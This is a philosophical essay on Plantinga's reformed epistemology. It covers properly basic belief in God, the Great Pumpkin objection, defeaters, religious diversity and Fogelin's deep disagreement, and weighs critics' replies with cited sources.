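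Plantinga agreed that people have some duties about what they believe. For example, a climber who sets the anchor for a 120-foot descent by rope should test it carefully before deciding that it is solid. But because of the regress problem, nobody can be obliged to have evidence for every belief. An evidentialist therefore needs to explain which beliefs are exempt and why belief in God isn't one of them.

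### The classical criterion

Plantinga found that account in classical foundationalism. Its criterion is that a belief is properly basic for someone if, and only if, it is of at least one of these kinds:

- *Self-evident*: the person sees that it is true just by understanding it, as with 2 + 1 = 3.
- *Evident to the senses*: the person can tell that it is true by looking, or by using another sense, as with "There is a tree in front of me."
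- *Incorrigible*: the person cannot believe it when it is false, and cannot believe its denial when it is true. "I seem to see a tree" is the usual example, since even someone who is hallucinating gets that right.

The definition of "incorrigible" needs both halves. A necessary truth is never false, so nobody can believe it when it is false, and it automatically meets the first half. With that half alone, every mathematical truth would be incorrigible, including those nobody has proved.

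Plantinga says that ancient and medieval foundationalists, such as Thomas Aquinas, accepted two kinds of belief as properly basic: those that are self-evident and those that are evident to the senses. Modern foundationalists, such as René Descartes and John Locke, wanted more certainty, so they replaced the second kind with incorrigible beliefs about one's own mind. Both groups held that any other belief is rational only if properly basic beliefs support it. The belief that God exists is none of these three kinds, so on this view a believer needs evidence for it.

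### Does the criterion fail its own test?

The criterion excludes many beliefs besides belief in God. Plantinga gives the example of remembering that he had lunch. He doesn't infer this from other beliefs, and it is not self-evident, incorrigible or evident to his senses, yet he seems perfectly rational to believe it. The same goes for our beliefs that other people have minds and that the world is more than five minutes old. He thinks the history of philosophy from Descartes to Hume shows that nobody has a good argument for such beliefs that starts from self-evident and incorrigible ones.

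A stubborn foundationalist could reply that people who believe in their lunch without argument are indeed irrational. So Plantinga adds an argument that the foundationalist breaks his or her own rule:

1. By the classical standard, it is rational to accept a claim only if it belongs to one of the three kinds, or if properly basic beliefs of those kinds support it.
2. The standard itself does not belong to any of them. People can understand it without believing it, nobody can check it by looking, and a person could be wrong about it.
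3. Nobody has produced a good argument for it from beliefs that do belong to them.
4. So, by the foundationalist's own standard, it is probably not rational to accept the standard.

He also considers a looser version, which adds any belief that nearly everyone accepts as basic. It has the same problem, since hardly anyone accepts the looser version itself as basic.

Premise 3 is the weak point because it describes only what philosophers have managed so far, and someone might find a better argument. Plantinga allows for this, so his conclusion includes the word "probably".

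### Quinn's reply

Philip Quinn (1985) tried to supply the missing argument in *In Search of the Foundations of Theism*, using a method that Plantinga himself had recommended. Plantinga thought we should collect clear examples of beliefs that are properly basic in certain circumstances, and of beliefs that are not, and then look for a criterion that fits them, rather than lay one down in advance. He added that Christians' criterion need only fit their own examples, whatever Russell's followers might think of them.

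Quinn replied that anyone can use this method, including foundationalists. A foundationalist might imagine having a visual experience of red and believing "Something looks red to me." She could say it is self-evident that this belief would be properly basic. She might then imagine hearing thunder and believing "Jove is expressing disapproval," and say it is self-evident that this belief would not be properly basic. With enough such examples, she could support her criterion from self-evident premises, as the criterion requires. Quinn concluded that the two sides were at a stand-off.

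In *The Foundations of Theism* (1986), Plantinga answered that judgments like these, about which beliefs are properly basic, are not self-evident. A properly basic belief must, among other things, not come from a mental defect, and people cannot tell that about themselves just by thinking. He was willing to make an exception for "Something looks red to me." But it is not self-evident that Jove does not exist, or that he did not design us to sense his anger when we hear thunder. So it can't be self-evident that someone who hears thunder and believes Jove is angry has gone wrong.

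I think Quinn's reply also has a gap that Plantinga did not press. — 

The examples of red and Jove fit many other rules equally well, including one that counts ordinary memories as properly basic. To get from these examples to the classical criterion, the foundationalist has to say it is self-evident that people need an argument before they may believe they had lunch, which few people find self-evident.

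The self-refutation argument therefore survives Quinn's criticism, but as a challenge rather than a proof. Alston (1985), a friendly critic, reached the same verdict in *Plantinga's Epistemology of Religious Belief*. He could not see how foundationalists would justify their criterion, but thought it premature to conclude that they never could.

Alston also pointed out that evidentialists do not need classical foundationalism. They could count memories and beliefs about other minds as properly basic without counting belief in God. Coherentists think that no beliefs are properly basic, so they can demand support for belief in God as they do for every other belief. And if Plantinga may judge particular cases without a general criterion, evidentialists may do the same. Plantinga's argument removes one reason for excluding belief in God, but, as he said, it does not follow that belief in God is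 properly basic.

### Basic but not groundless

Plantinga gave his positive account in *Is Belief in God Properly Basic?* (1981). It begins with three ordinary beliefs: "I see a tree," "I had breakfast this morning" and "That person is angry." People normally hold such beliefs without inferring them from others. Someone who looks at a tree doesn't infer that there is probably a tree from the belief "I am having a tree-like experience." The person is attending to the tree and may have no beliefs about the experience.

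The experience still matters, because without it the person would not be justified in believing the tree is there. Plantinga calls it the *ground* of the belief. A ground is a circumstance that justifies a belief, whereas evidence, in his sense, is another belief from which the person reasons. His general formula is that a person in condition C is justified in taking a proposition p as basic. The condition includes more than the experience. Someone who sees a wall that looks rose-coloured, but knows that they are wearing rose-coloured glasses, is not justified in believing that the wall is that colour.

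Plantinga says that some beliefs about God are also properly basic in the right circumstances. Following the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin, he holds that people have a tendency to see God's hand in the world when they look at a flower or the night sky. Someone who reads the Bible may have a deep sense that God is speaking to them. After doing something wrong or wicked, a person may feel guilty in God's sight and believe "God disapproves of what I have done," and after confessing may believe "God forgives me."

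Strictly speaking, the basic belief is probably "God is speaking to me" rather than "God exists", which follows immediately from it, as "There are trees" follows from "I see a tree."

Quinn thought it made little difference whether such beliefs were basic. A cautious believer could start from "It seems to me that God is speaking to me" and infer that God is speaking, with no loss of justification. Plantinga disagreed, for a reason that also applies to belief in hands and trees. He followed the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who held that "It seems to me that I see a hand" is poor evidence that there is a hand, because nobody has a good non-circular argument from the first claim to the second. If our belief in hands depended on such an argument, it would have little support. Reid concluded that perception justifies the belief directly.

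The comparison with perception shows how a belief could be rational without an argument, but it doesn't show that religious experience justifies any belief. Quinn noted that non-sceptical philosophers generally agree that sense experience is reliable in the right conditions, but have no such agreement about experiences of God. Alston accepted most of Plantinga's position, but observed that Plantinga offered no positive argument for it and only attacked evidentialism and answered objections. A further problem is whether the same defence would cover any belief at all, such as belief in the Great Pumpkin.

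### Basic beliefs can still be defeated

A basic belief is still open to criticism. In *Son of Great Pumpkin?*, a part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga rejects the philosopher Michael Martin's charge that being basic makes a belief immune to criticism. If a friend says that she spent the summer in the mountains, people usually believe her without first arguing that she is honest. But they can still learn something that gives them reason to stop believing her.

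Such a discovery is called a defeater. Quinn argued that educated adults know of substantial defeaters for belief in God, above all the amount of suffering in the world. He thought belief in God could be properly basic for such people only if they had an even better reason to reject each defeater, and he doubted many did.

Plantinga gave two answers. First, a believer who finds a mistake in an argument against God has dealt with that argument, and does not also need an argument that God exists. Second, a basic belief can sometimes outweigh the evidence against it. He illustrates this with a story about himself, in which he writes to a colleague offering a bribe for a glowing reference. The colleague passes the letter to the head of department, and it disappears from the head's office. Plantinga had a motive and an opportunity to steal it, he has done such things before, and a reliable witness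 reports seeing him furtively entering the office. But he clearly remembers spending the whole afternoon alone in the woods.

Plantinga's colleagues reasonably think he is guilty, and he knows everything they know. Yet he reasonably believes he is innocent, although he has only his memory to set against their evidence. So reasonable people can disagree about a plain matter of fact, even after sharing all the evidence they can put into words.

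He thinks belief in God can work the same way. If God spoke to Moses from the burning bush, a Freudian who explained religious belief as wishful thinking would not have given Moses enough reason to doubt it. This is plausible *if* God spoke to Moses. But in the story of the letter, both sides agree that memory is generally reliable, and the colleagues can understand how Plantinga might know something they don't. An atheist does not accept that believers have any comparable source of knowledge about God.

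### Plantinga's theory of warrant

Plantinga needed a more general theory to say when a belief has this kind of standing. He developed one in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) and applied it to religion in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). "Warrant" is his term for whatever makes a true belief knowledge, when the belief has enough of it. An incurable pessimist who is sure that the stock market will fall tomorrow may turn out to be right, but he didn't know it would fall, because his belief lacked warrant. Warrant also differs from doing one's best, since someone with brain damage may reason as conscientiously as possible and still have beliefs with no warrant.

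Plantinga holds that a belief has warrant only if it meets four conditions:

1. The faculties that produce it are working properly. He compares them to a heart, which is not working properly if it beats 160 times a minute in an adult at rest.
2. The environment suits those faculties. He imagines a person with excellent faculties who wakes up on a planet near Alpha Centauri. The elephants there are invisible and give off radiation that makes humans believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. Even if there happens to be a trumpet, in a soundproof booth, the person does not know that there is.
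3. The relevant part of the faculties' design aims at true belief. A patient may recover better by being unrealistically hopeful, but a mechanism that produces hope for that purpose aims at survival.
4. The design is a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way are very likely to be true. Hume once imagined that the world was the botched first effort of an infant god. Plantinga adds that such a god might make thinkers who confuse horses with hearses even when they are working exactly as designed.

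The more firmly a person holds a belief that meets these conditions, the more warrant it has. "Design" here does not have to imply a designer. Plantinga allows at this stage that evolution might have given our faculties their purposes, although he argues elsewhere that nobody has explained proper function without God.

Critics showed that a belief could meet all four conditions and still be true by luck. In an earlier example from Russell, someone looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The person's eyes and mind are working well, and both are suited to the environment on Earth. Plantinga conceded the point in *Respondeo* (1996) and added that a person's immediate surroundings must not be misleading. He later suggested, tentatively, that the surroundings are favourable if the belief is highly probable given what the person can detect through the glance, or other act,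 that produced it, and stays so when any fact they can't detect that way is added. The stopped clock fails this test because the belief about the time is no longer highly probable once we add the fact that the clock stopped yesterday.

### If God exists, belief in God is probably warranted

Plantinga then describes how belief in God could meet the conditions. Suppose God gave humans a natural sense of God, which Calvin called the *sensus divinitatis*. In the right circumstances, such as under a starry sky or after a wicked act, it produces beliefs about God directly, as eyesight produces beliefs about trees. For specifically Christian beliefs, Plantinga adds that sin has damaged this sense and the Holy Spirit repairs it, as *Plantinga's Reformed Epistemology and His Mature Account of Warranted Belief* (exapologist, 2012) explains. If all this is true, the beliefs come from faculties working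 properly, in the environment God made for them, according to a good design aimed at truth.

Plantinga offers this as a possible model, but he also argues that if God exists, something like it is probably correct, because God would want people to know him and would have given them the means. If God does not exist, there is nothing for a sense of God to detect, and belief in God probably comes from a process that is not aimed at truth or fails to reach it. So belief in God is probably warranted if it is true and unwarranted if it is false.

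This matters because many critics call belief in God irrational without claiming to know that it is false. They often cite Sigmund Freud's theory that religion comes from wishful thinking. On Plantinga's theory, such an origin counts against the warrant of religious belief only if God does not use wishing to lead people to the truth, and a critic who rules out that possibility is already assuming a good deal about God. Plantinga concludes that people's views about which beliefs are warranted depend on what they think human beings are, and therefore on their metaphysics or religion.

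A little arithmetic makes the structure clear. Suppose a believer and an atheist agree that belief in God has a 90 percent chance of being warranted if God exists (G), and a 10 percent chance if not. These numbers are only for illustration. Then the probability that the belief is warranted (W) is

P(W) = 0.9 × P(G) + 0.1 × (1 − P(G)).

The believer, who is 95 percent sure that God exists, calculates an 86 percent probability that belief in God is warranted. The atheist, who gives God's existence a 5 percent chance, calculates 14 percent. They agree on the theory of warrant and on the formula, so their results differ only because they disagree about whether God exists.

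The argument does not show that God exists, because the formula needs a value for P(G) that the theory does not supply. Each person has to put in their own, so an atheist can accept every step and conclude that belief in God is probably unwarranted.

### Can a critic avoid arguing about God?

The philosophers Dawes and Jong think a critic could challenge religious belief without assuming atheism. In a passage that exapologist (2014) quotes in *dawes and jong on defeating christians*, they say the critic could offer a better account of what causes religious belief and show that this cause is unreliable. Suppose psychologists found that the same process leads people in some countries to believe in a single God and people in others to believe in many. These beliefs can't all be true, so the process would be unreliable whatever the truth about God.

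A Christian could reply that Christian belief comes from a different process, because the Holy Spirit has repaired the believer's sense of God. Whether that is so depends, as Plantinga said, on whether Christianity is true. But the Christian has added a claim to meet the objection, and a critic can fairly ask for independent evidence of the repair. Plantinga's conclusion is weaker against critics who have evidence about the source of religious belief than against those who merely assume that the source is disreputable.

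The English philosopher Richard Swinburne had a different complaint, which Plantinga quotes in *Rationality and Public Evidence*. Swinburne thought that most atheists, and many believers, worry about whether Christian belief is probably true given our evidence. Plantinga's theory does not answer that question, which seems more neutral than whether the belief is warranted.

Swinburne's question is neutral only as far as people agree about what the evidence includes. Plantinga gives the example of Feike, a man from Friesland in the Netherlands. If nine out of ten Frisians can't swim, Feike probably can't. But if he is a lifeguard, and 99 out of 100 Frisian lifeguards can swim, he probably can. Everyone should therefore use all their relevant evidence. Plantinga asks why a believer's evidence can't include the belief that God exists, if that belief is properly basic. An atheist would not allow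 this, so Swinburne's question can lead back to the dispute about starting points. This happens less often when both sides can find a large body of evidence that neither disputes.

The creationist could adapt Plantinga's argument to the age of the Earth. If God inspired Genesis as a literal chronicle and gave its readers a reliable ability to recognise this, their belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old may well be warranted. The geologist cannot refute this by objecting that the creationist has no argument for trusting Genesis. But the geologist can use the lead in meteorites and ores to argue that the belief is false, without disputing the creationist's rationality. Plantinga holds that a false belief cannot have enough warrant for knowledge. The creationist may answer that trust in scripture outweighs the evidence from lead, as Plantinga's memory of the woods outweighed the witness's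 testimony. The creationist would then have to explain why a reading of Genesis deserves as much trust about the Earth's age as a clear memory does about the same afternoon.

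## Can any belief at all be declared basic?

If people can reasonably believe in God without an argument, what else can they reasonably believe without one? Plantinga raised this worry against his own view in 1981, as the Great Pumpkin objection. The name comes from the comic strip *Peanuts*, in which a boy called Linus waits in a pumpkin patch every Halloween for a being that never appears. The objector asks why belief in the Great Pumpkin, voodoo or astrology can't be properly basic too. Someone might even believe he could fly around the room by flapping his arms, and answer every criticism by saying that this belief was basic. If the objector is right, anyone losing an argument about a fact can avoid defending the disputed belief by declaring it basic.

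### Criteria built from examples

Plantinga answered that people can reject a criterion without accepting everything it excluded. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century held, roughly, that a statement about the world has no meaning unless experience could verify it. Someone who rejects that test can still say that Lewis Carroll's line about "slithy toves" makes no sense. Similarly, someone who rejects classical foundationalism can still say that belief in the Great Pumpkin is not properly basic.

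Plantinga did not think he needed a new criterion before he could deny that belief in the Great Pumpkin is basic. His method, which Quinn borrowed and which goes back to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, starts with clear examples and requires the criterion to fit them. Belief in the Great Pumpkin can be one of the clear examples of a belief that is not basic.

People can disagree about which examples a criterion for properly basic beliefs should fit, and Plantinga held that Christians need to fit theirs only to their own examples. Suppose a Christian community and a secular one both follow this procedure. Both count "I see a tree" and "I had breakfast" as properly basic in the usual circumstances, and both exclude belief in the Great Pumpkin. The Christians also include "God is speaking to me" when someone reads the Bible and has a deep sense that this is so. The secular community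 considers the same belief, in the same circumstances, clearly not properly basic. The two communities therefore reach conflicting criteria, even though neither has misapplied the method.

Quinn objected that "this is a game any number can play", including followers of Muhammad, the Buddha and the Korean religious leader Sun Myung Moon. Plantinga accepted this in his 1986 reply, calling it "just life in philosophy". Aquinas and Freud would disagree about what people believe when their minds are working properly, so they would start from different examples of basic beliefs. At least one of them would reach a mistaken criterion, yet both might have followed the correct procedure. Plantinga added that deductive reasoning also leads people with different premises to different conclusions, and nobody counts that as a defect in deduction.

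But a criterion of proper basicality is supposed to determine which beliefs people may start from, whereas nobody expects deduction to determine their starting premises. If a community fits its criterion to the beliefs it already starts from, it can't use that criterion to decide whether to keep them.

Still, a community's examples can be corrected. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Plantinga describes the case of the logician Gottlob Frege, who took it as basic that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell then considered the condition of *not being a member of itself*. The set of everything that meets this condition would both be and not be a member of itself, so it cannot exist. Russell could correct Frege because they both rejected contradictions. Communities with different examples can correct each other in the same way, to the extent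 that they share other beliefs or rules that bear on the examples.

### Absurd beliefs and rival communities

Critics of Plantinga make two charges that are easy to confuse. One is that his method certifies absurd beliefs, and the other is that it leaves rival communities with no way to settle their dispute.

Bredo Johnsen argued in *Basic Theistic Belief* (1986) that Plantinga had partly misconceived the Great Pumpkin objection and could not rebut it. As Johnsen states the objection, if Plantinga's argument shows that belief in God is properly basic, a parallel argument shows the same for belief in the Great Pumpkin. That result is absurd, so Plantinga's argument can't have shown anything.

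One can resist the absurd result without a criterion, because there is plenty of evidence against the Great Pumpkin. People can watch the pumpkin patch on Halloween and see that nothing rises from it, and we know that a cartoonist made the story up. So even if Linus's belief started out properly basic, it wouldn't stay that way once he learned these things. A Christian might add that their belief has a much better history, since large communities have lived by it and argued over it for two thousand years. That distinguishes Christianity from the Great Pumpkin, but Hindus and Buddhists can point to even longer histories.

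Michael Martin granted that Plantinga did not have to accept voodoo beliefs as rational. But he argued that followers of voodoo could claim their beliefs were rational because they were basic in the voodoo community, and that devil worshippers, flat-earthers and believers in fairies could say the same of theirs. Martin called Plantinga's view "radically relativistic".

Plantinga named this objection "Son of Great Pumpkin" and set it out as an argument. If Christian philosophers can legitimately claim that belief in God is properly basic, then the philosophers of any community can legitimately claim the same for their own beliefs, however bizarre. But philosophers can't legitimately claim this for just any belief, so Christian philosophers can't claim it for belief in God.

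Plantinga's answer depends on what "rational" and "legitimately" mean. If a belief is rational when holding it violates no intellectual duty, voodoo beliefs may well be rational, since a person who has heard them from trusted elders since childhood may have done nothing wrong. He says they may also be rational if "rational" means that the belief is a sensible response to the person's own experience. On either reading, the voodoo philosophers' claim can't be used to refute anyone.

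The interesting case is when both words mean "warranted". If Christianity is true and God gave people a reliable way of knowing it, then a Christian philosopher who argues from Christian beliefs to the conclusion that they are properly basic has warranted premises. Suppose also that voodoo began in confusion, or in somebody's bid for power, and that later believers learned it from people who had no warrant to pass on. Plantinga compares these believers to a child whose parents teach that the stars are pinholes in a canvas stretched over the Earth each night. The child's mind may be working perfectly, but the belief still lacks warrant. So a voodoo philosopher could give an argument of the same form as the Christian's, but only the Christian's conclusion would be warranted.

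This refutes the argument as Plantinga set it out, but only if we assume that Christianity is true and voodoo is false. If we assume the reverse, the voodoo philosopher may be the one with warrant. So someone who doesn't already know which community is right can't use this refutation to decide which to believe.

Plantinga conceded much of this. He had argued that Christian belief is probably warranted if it is true, and he asked whether people could argue the same for any set of beliefs at all. He said they could not for voodoo, a flat Earth, Hume's scepticism or naturalism (the view that there is no God or anything like God), though he gave reasons only for the last two. But he thought they probably could for Judaism, Islam, and some forms of Hinduism, Buddhism and American Indian religion.

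The French philosopher Denis Diderot said of Pascal's wager, an argument for adopting Christian belief, that "An Imam could just as well reason this way". In *The 'Diderot Objection' to Plantinga's Reformed Epistemology*, Aijaz (2023) argues that Muslims could use Plantinga's defence just as well.

The objection that Plantinga's method lets people declare absurd beliefs basic mostly fails, because he can reject such a belief when there is evidence against it or its source. The objection that rival communities can follow the method and reach conflicting results succeeds. Plantinga agrees that this can happen, but he doesn't think a better method is available.

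In *Plantinga and the Great Pumpkin Revisited*, Hojjati (2025) restates this second charge as a problem about disagreement between sincere believers. A Reformed Christian's belief in God feels immediate and compelling, and so does a devout Hindu's belief in Vishnu. Each can say that their own faculties are working properly and the other's are not. Hojjati asks what the Christian can say against the Hindu's belief without relying on Christian doctrine, and finds no answer in Plantinga's theory. Hojjati also argues that learning about the other believer gives each one evidence about how reliable their own faculties are.

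Hojjati goes too far in treating Plantinga's theory as closed to outside challenge. On Hojjati's reading, evidence counts against a belief only if the believer judges that evidence compelling, but Plantinga's account of how beliefs lose their standing is stricter.

### How a basic belief loses its standing

According to Plantinga, a new claim is a defeater for one of your beliefs if, given everything else you believe, you can't rationally keep that belief once you accept the claim. You may stubbornly keep it anyway, but that would be irrational.

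Plantinga distinguishes two main kinds:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. You see what looks like a sheep in a distant field, and the owner tells you that there are no sheep there, only a dog that looks like one from a distance.
- An *undercutting* defeater removes your reason for the belief without showing that it is false. In an example from the philosopher John Pollock, you see red-looking gadgets on an assembly line, and the supervisor tells you that a red light is shining on them. They may still be red, but you can no longer tell by looking.

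Whether something counts as a defeater depends on what else the person believes. Plantinga imagines two people who both believe, correctly, that the University of Aberdeen was founded in 1495, and who then read in a guidebook that it was founded in 1595. The one who trusts guidebooks has a defeater, but the other has none because he already knows that this guidebook has the date wrong. Hojjati's complaint is right on this point. A creationist who already believes that fallen human reason misleads geologists will treat a geology textbook the way the second reader treats the guidebook. But the second reader can explain how he knows about the error, and it is fair to ask the creationist for a similar explanation.

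A basic belief can also withstand evidence against it. In Plantinga's story of the missing letter, his memory of a walk in the woods outweighed strong evidence that he was a thief. He calls such a belief an "intrinsic defeater-defeater", because it defeats the contrary evidence without help from any other belief. He is willing to accept the rule that a person can rationally keep a basic belief only if it has more warrant than the defeater.

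This works better against rebutting evidence than against undercutting evidence. Suppose Plantinga learned from a doctor that he had taken a drug that gives people vivid false memories of walks. He could hardly answer that he clearly remembered the walk. The doctor's news would take away his reason for denying that he stole the letter, without adding to the evidence that he did. Similarly, a believer with a strong sense of God's presence may reasonably hold out against an argument that God doesn't exist, but it is harder to use that sense to answer evidence that such feelings are unreliable.

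### Plantinga on religious diversity

The existence of other religions might be a defeater of this kind. Plantinga considers a Christian who knows other religions well, admires the piety and intelligence of their followers, and has no proof that would convince them. He asks whether this person can still rationally believe that Christianity is true and that whatever conflicts with it is false.

The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg gives one argument that she can't, based on probability. Suppose she thinks her religion has a 30 percent chance of being true, and each of seven incompatible alternatives has a 10 percent chance. She considers her religion three times as likely as any rival, but by her own figures it is probably false.

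Plantinga asks what evidence a Christian is supposed to base these probabilities on. If it includes everything she believes, it already includes Christianity, which then has a probability of 1. If it leaves out her Christian beliefs, a low probability need not matter, because she doesn't base those beliefs on her other beliefs. He compares her to a bridge player who picks up a hand with all the sevens and eights. The odds against that hand are about 585,000 to 1, but the player still rationally believes she holds it because she can see the cards.

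The example shows that an improbable belief can be rational if it has a source of its own. But a bridge player can show the other three players her cards, and they will see the same hand, while religious believers have no such way to show each other what they are responding to. If the players looked at the same hand and reported different cards, they would all have reason to doubt what they saw.

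The other argument is that continuing to believe is arrogant or arbitrary. The scholar of religion Wilfred Cantwell Smith thought it insensitive to tell devout people of other faiths that they were totally wrong about God. Plantinga concedes that his Christian must think other people are mistaken and that she has something of great value that they lack. This follows from believing anything that others deny. He admits that he could be "seriously, dreadfully, fatally wrong" about what matters most to him, but he considers this risk part of being human and denies that the variety of religions gives him a defeater.

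The Christian is being arbitrary if she treats similar cases differently. She thinks her case is different because God has revealed himself to Christians in a special way. Karbasizadeh (2007), in *Critical Examination of Plantinga's Defense of Christian Exclusivism*, replies that she needs independent evidence of this special source of knowledge, and that without it religious diversity defeats her belief. This differs from the demand for evidence that Plantinga originally rejected, although he would say it is the same. That demand applied to a basic belief before anything had counted against it. Here, the Christian has learned that a kind of experience like hers leads other people to conflicting beliefs, and Karbasizadeh wants a reason to think that her experience is the exception. Similarly, if ten thermometers in a room give ten different readings, the owner of one needs a reason to think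 that hers is accurate.

### Is there a natural tendency to believe in God?

In 1981 Plantinga suggested that God differs from the Great Pumpkin in a relevant way, because God may have given people a natural tendency to see his hand in the world, whereas there is no Great Pumpkin and no natural tendency to believe in one. The claim that there is no Great Pumpkin assumes what Linus denies. But whether people have a natural tendency to believe something is a question about human psychology, which evidence can help answer.

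Plantinga took the idea from Calvin, who quoted Cicero's saying that no nation is so barbarous as to lack the conviction that there is a God. Following Calvin, Plantinga says that without sin we would all believe in God as readily as we believe in the existence of other people or the past.

Maitzen (2006), in *Divine hiddenness and the demographics of theism*, argues that the spread of religious belief makes such an innate capacity unlikely. Using the CIA's *World Factbook* for 2004, he compares two countries:

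| | Population | Main religion | Share who believe in a personal God |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 26 million | Islam, at least 95% | at least 95% |
| Thailand | 65 million | Buddhism, 95% | at most 5% |

On these figures, people in Thailand are at least nineteen times as likely not to believe in God as people in Saudi Arabia. Innate capacities such as hearing and the ability to learn a language don't vary that much between countries. For example, no country has a population that is almost entirely deaf.

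The figures are rough because Maitzen infers people's beliefs from the religion they belong to. Leaving Islam is a crime in Saudi Arabia, so some unbelievers there probably don't say so. Plantinga also counts some forms of Buddhism as theistic, which would raise the figure for Thailand. These corrections would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

A defender of Calvin can reply that sin has damaged the innate sense of God and that only God's grace repairs it. Maitzen answers that this leaves unexplained why God repairs it so much more often in one country than in another. The reply is a particular problem for Christians, because if the Holy Spirit repairs the sense by bringing people to Christian belief, it should work mainly among Christians, yet almost everyone in Saudi Arabia believes in God without being Christian. Social scientists can explain the whole pattern by culture and politics,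 since people mostly take up the religion of those around them.

Max Baker-Hytch offered a different reply in 2016, based on how people depend on one another for knowledge. If God had good reason to make us depend on each other this way, we would expect beliefs, including beliefs about God, to cluster by place. In *Divine hiddenness, the demographics of theism, and mutual epistemic dependence*, Blanton (2023) argues that even if this reply explains why God would allow such clustering, it makes belief in God depend heavily on testimony and so leaves a smaller role for an innate sense of God.

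Another defence is an analogy with language. Every healthy child can learn to speak, but a child in Riyadh learns Arabic and a child in Bangkok learns Thai. An innate religious capacity might likewise produce different beliefs in different places. Maitzen himself notes that anthropologists find religion, in the broadest sense, in every culture. People may well have a natural tendency to believe in unseen beings of some kind.

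But a general tendency to believe in unseen beings does not help Plantinga much, because it leads people in different countries to conflicting beliefs, and Dawes and Jong object to any process that does this. People in different countries also learn different languages, but that is not a problem because languages, unlike beliefs about God, are not true or false. The tendency would not even clearly distinguish God from the Great Pumpkin, who is also an unseen being.

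### What outside evidence can still do

Outsiders can still test what a basic belief implies about things everyone can observe. Plantinga remarks that many people were probably once warranted in believing the Earth is flat. They then learned how ships disappear over the horizon, and later generations saw satellite photographs. This evidence counts against the belief whether or not it was basic.

Outsiders can also study where a belief comes from. If a creationist says that the Earth's age simply becomes clear to anyone who reads Genesis with an open heart, outsiders can point out that many devout Christians read the same chapters without forming that belief. The creationist may reply that those readers resisted what God was telling them. That is a further claim about people, so others can ask how he knows it and whether he could identify the resistant readers without first asking them how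 old they think the Earth is.

Some beliefs are more open to this kind of testing than others. A claimed age for the Earth can conflict with measurements of lead in rocks and meteorites. The belief that God exists implies much less about what anyone will observe, so critics have to rely on evidence that is harder to interpret, such as the amount of suffering in the world or how belief in God is distributed. "God forgives me" implies even less, and it is hard to think of a measurement that could count against it.

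## Can argument settle anything between people who share no framework?

A geologist who uses the lead in meteorites to argue against a young Earth is counting on the creationist to accept some of the same standards. Robert Fogelin was pessimistic about deep disagreements because he thought all argument relies on such shared standards, and that people who lack them can't really argue at all. He was right that argument gets harder as people share less, but it is difficult to find two people who share so little that argument is useless, especially when they disagree about a fact.

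### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted 2005) starts with two people running errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to leave the supermarket until last so that the ice cream won't melt. These remarks count as reasons only because both people, without needing to say so, know the local roads and prefer fresh fish to spoiled fish.

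Fogelin calls an argument *normal* if the people in it share a broad background of beliefs and preferences, as well as procedures for settling their differences. If two baseball fans disagree about whether Rod Carew hit more triples last year than George Brett, they look it up in the record book. Record books can contain mistakes, and fans know how to show that an entry is wrong. But if somebody asked why anyone should trust record books at all, the fans would dismiss the question.

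Even rude remarks about other people's arguments depend on common ground. Calling someone pig-headed means that they are resisting reasons they would find convincing if they had less at stake. That makes sense only if the reasons are good by the person's own standards.

Fogelin took much of this from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks, published in 1969. Wittgenstein compared some of our convictions to hinges, which must stay in place for a door to turn. A hinge commitment is a conviction that must stay fixed for doubt and inquiry to be possible. For example, a historian who doubts the date of a letter does not also doubt that the Earth existed a century ago, because then checking the date would be pointless.

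Two people whose basic commitments conflict have a deep disagreement. They may both be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and still disagree. Fogelin thinks they lack the shared framework they would need in order to argue at all, not just to argue successfully, so when one of them says "this proves it", the statement no longer works as an argument.

Fogelin objects to the suggestion that people who share no framework should argue openly about their underlying principles, because each such principle is part of a larger system whose parts support one another. Someone who believes that a fertilised egg has a soul, for example, holds this belief as part of a religious tradition with its own revelation, models and ways of living.

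He ends with a case from Wittgenstein about people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. If we call this wrong, Wittgenstein asked, aren't we just using our own practice as a base from which to attack theirs? We could give these people reasons, but he doubted that reasons would go far: "At the end of reasons comes persuasion."

### Do disputes about facts fit the pattern?

Fogelin's examples, abortion and affirmative action, are largely moral. Opponents of affirmative action quotas argue that they are unfair to individuals, because they benefit some people who never suffered from prejudice and disadvantage others who never profited from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another, so the debt is between groups. Fogelin thinks the two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims. He considers this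 typical of deep disagreements, which he says are "immune to appeals to facts".

A disagreement about the age of the Earth cannot be immune in quite that way, because the Earth's age is a fact. Still, the geologist and the creationist might agree about every instrument reading and disagree about the age, which comes close to what Fogelin described.

*What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) uses a case like this as its main example. Henry is a young-earth creationist, and his neighbour Richard is an atheist who accepts the geology. Besides the Earth's age, they disagree about whether God exists, whether the fossil record is evidence, and much else. Ranalli contrasts them with two diners who get different totals for a restaurant bill. The diners can find the mistake by redoing the sum, but it is hard to see how Henry could persuade Richard by going through his reasons again.

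So Fogelin's thesis does apply to some disputes about facts. But factual claims, unlike many moral claims, are connected to other facts. Someone who comes to believe that groups have moral claims need not expect to observe anything new, whereas people who trust an oracle expect its predictions to come true. If the oracle predicts that a bridge will hold and it collapses, they see it collapse as clearly as the physicist does. They then need an excuse for the oracle, and even if they have one ready, the physicist can dispute it.

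Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, doubts that even Fogelin's moral examples fit his definition. People who disagree about abortion can usually appeal to more basic moral principles that they share. If so, they have the common background that argument was supposed to require.

### Agreement as the result of argument

Lugg (1986) had made a similar complaint in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, soon after Fogelin's paper appeared. He pointed out that the debates over abortion and quotas contain plenty of real argument, some of it very good, even though they have not ended in agreement.

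Fogelin treats shared beliefs as something people must have to appeal to before they start arguing. Lugg's main objection is that people often reach shared beliefs by arguing. They may discover a weakness in their own position or an unexpected strength in the other one, then revise their views and argue again. Retreating to neutral ground is only one way to proceed, and its failure today does not show that reasoning will never help.

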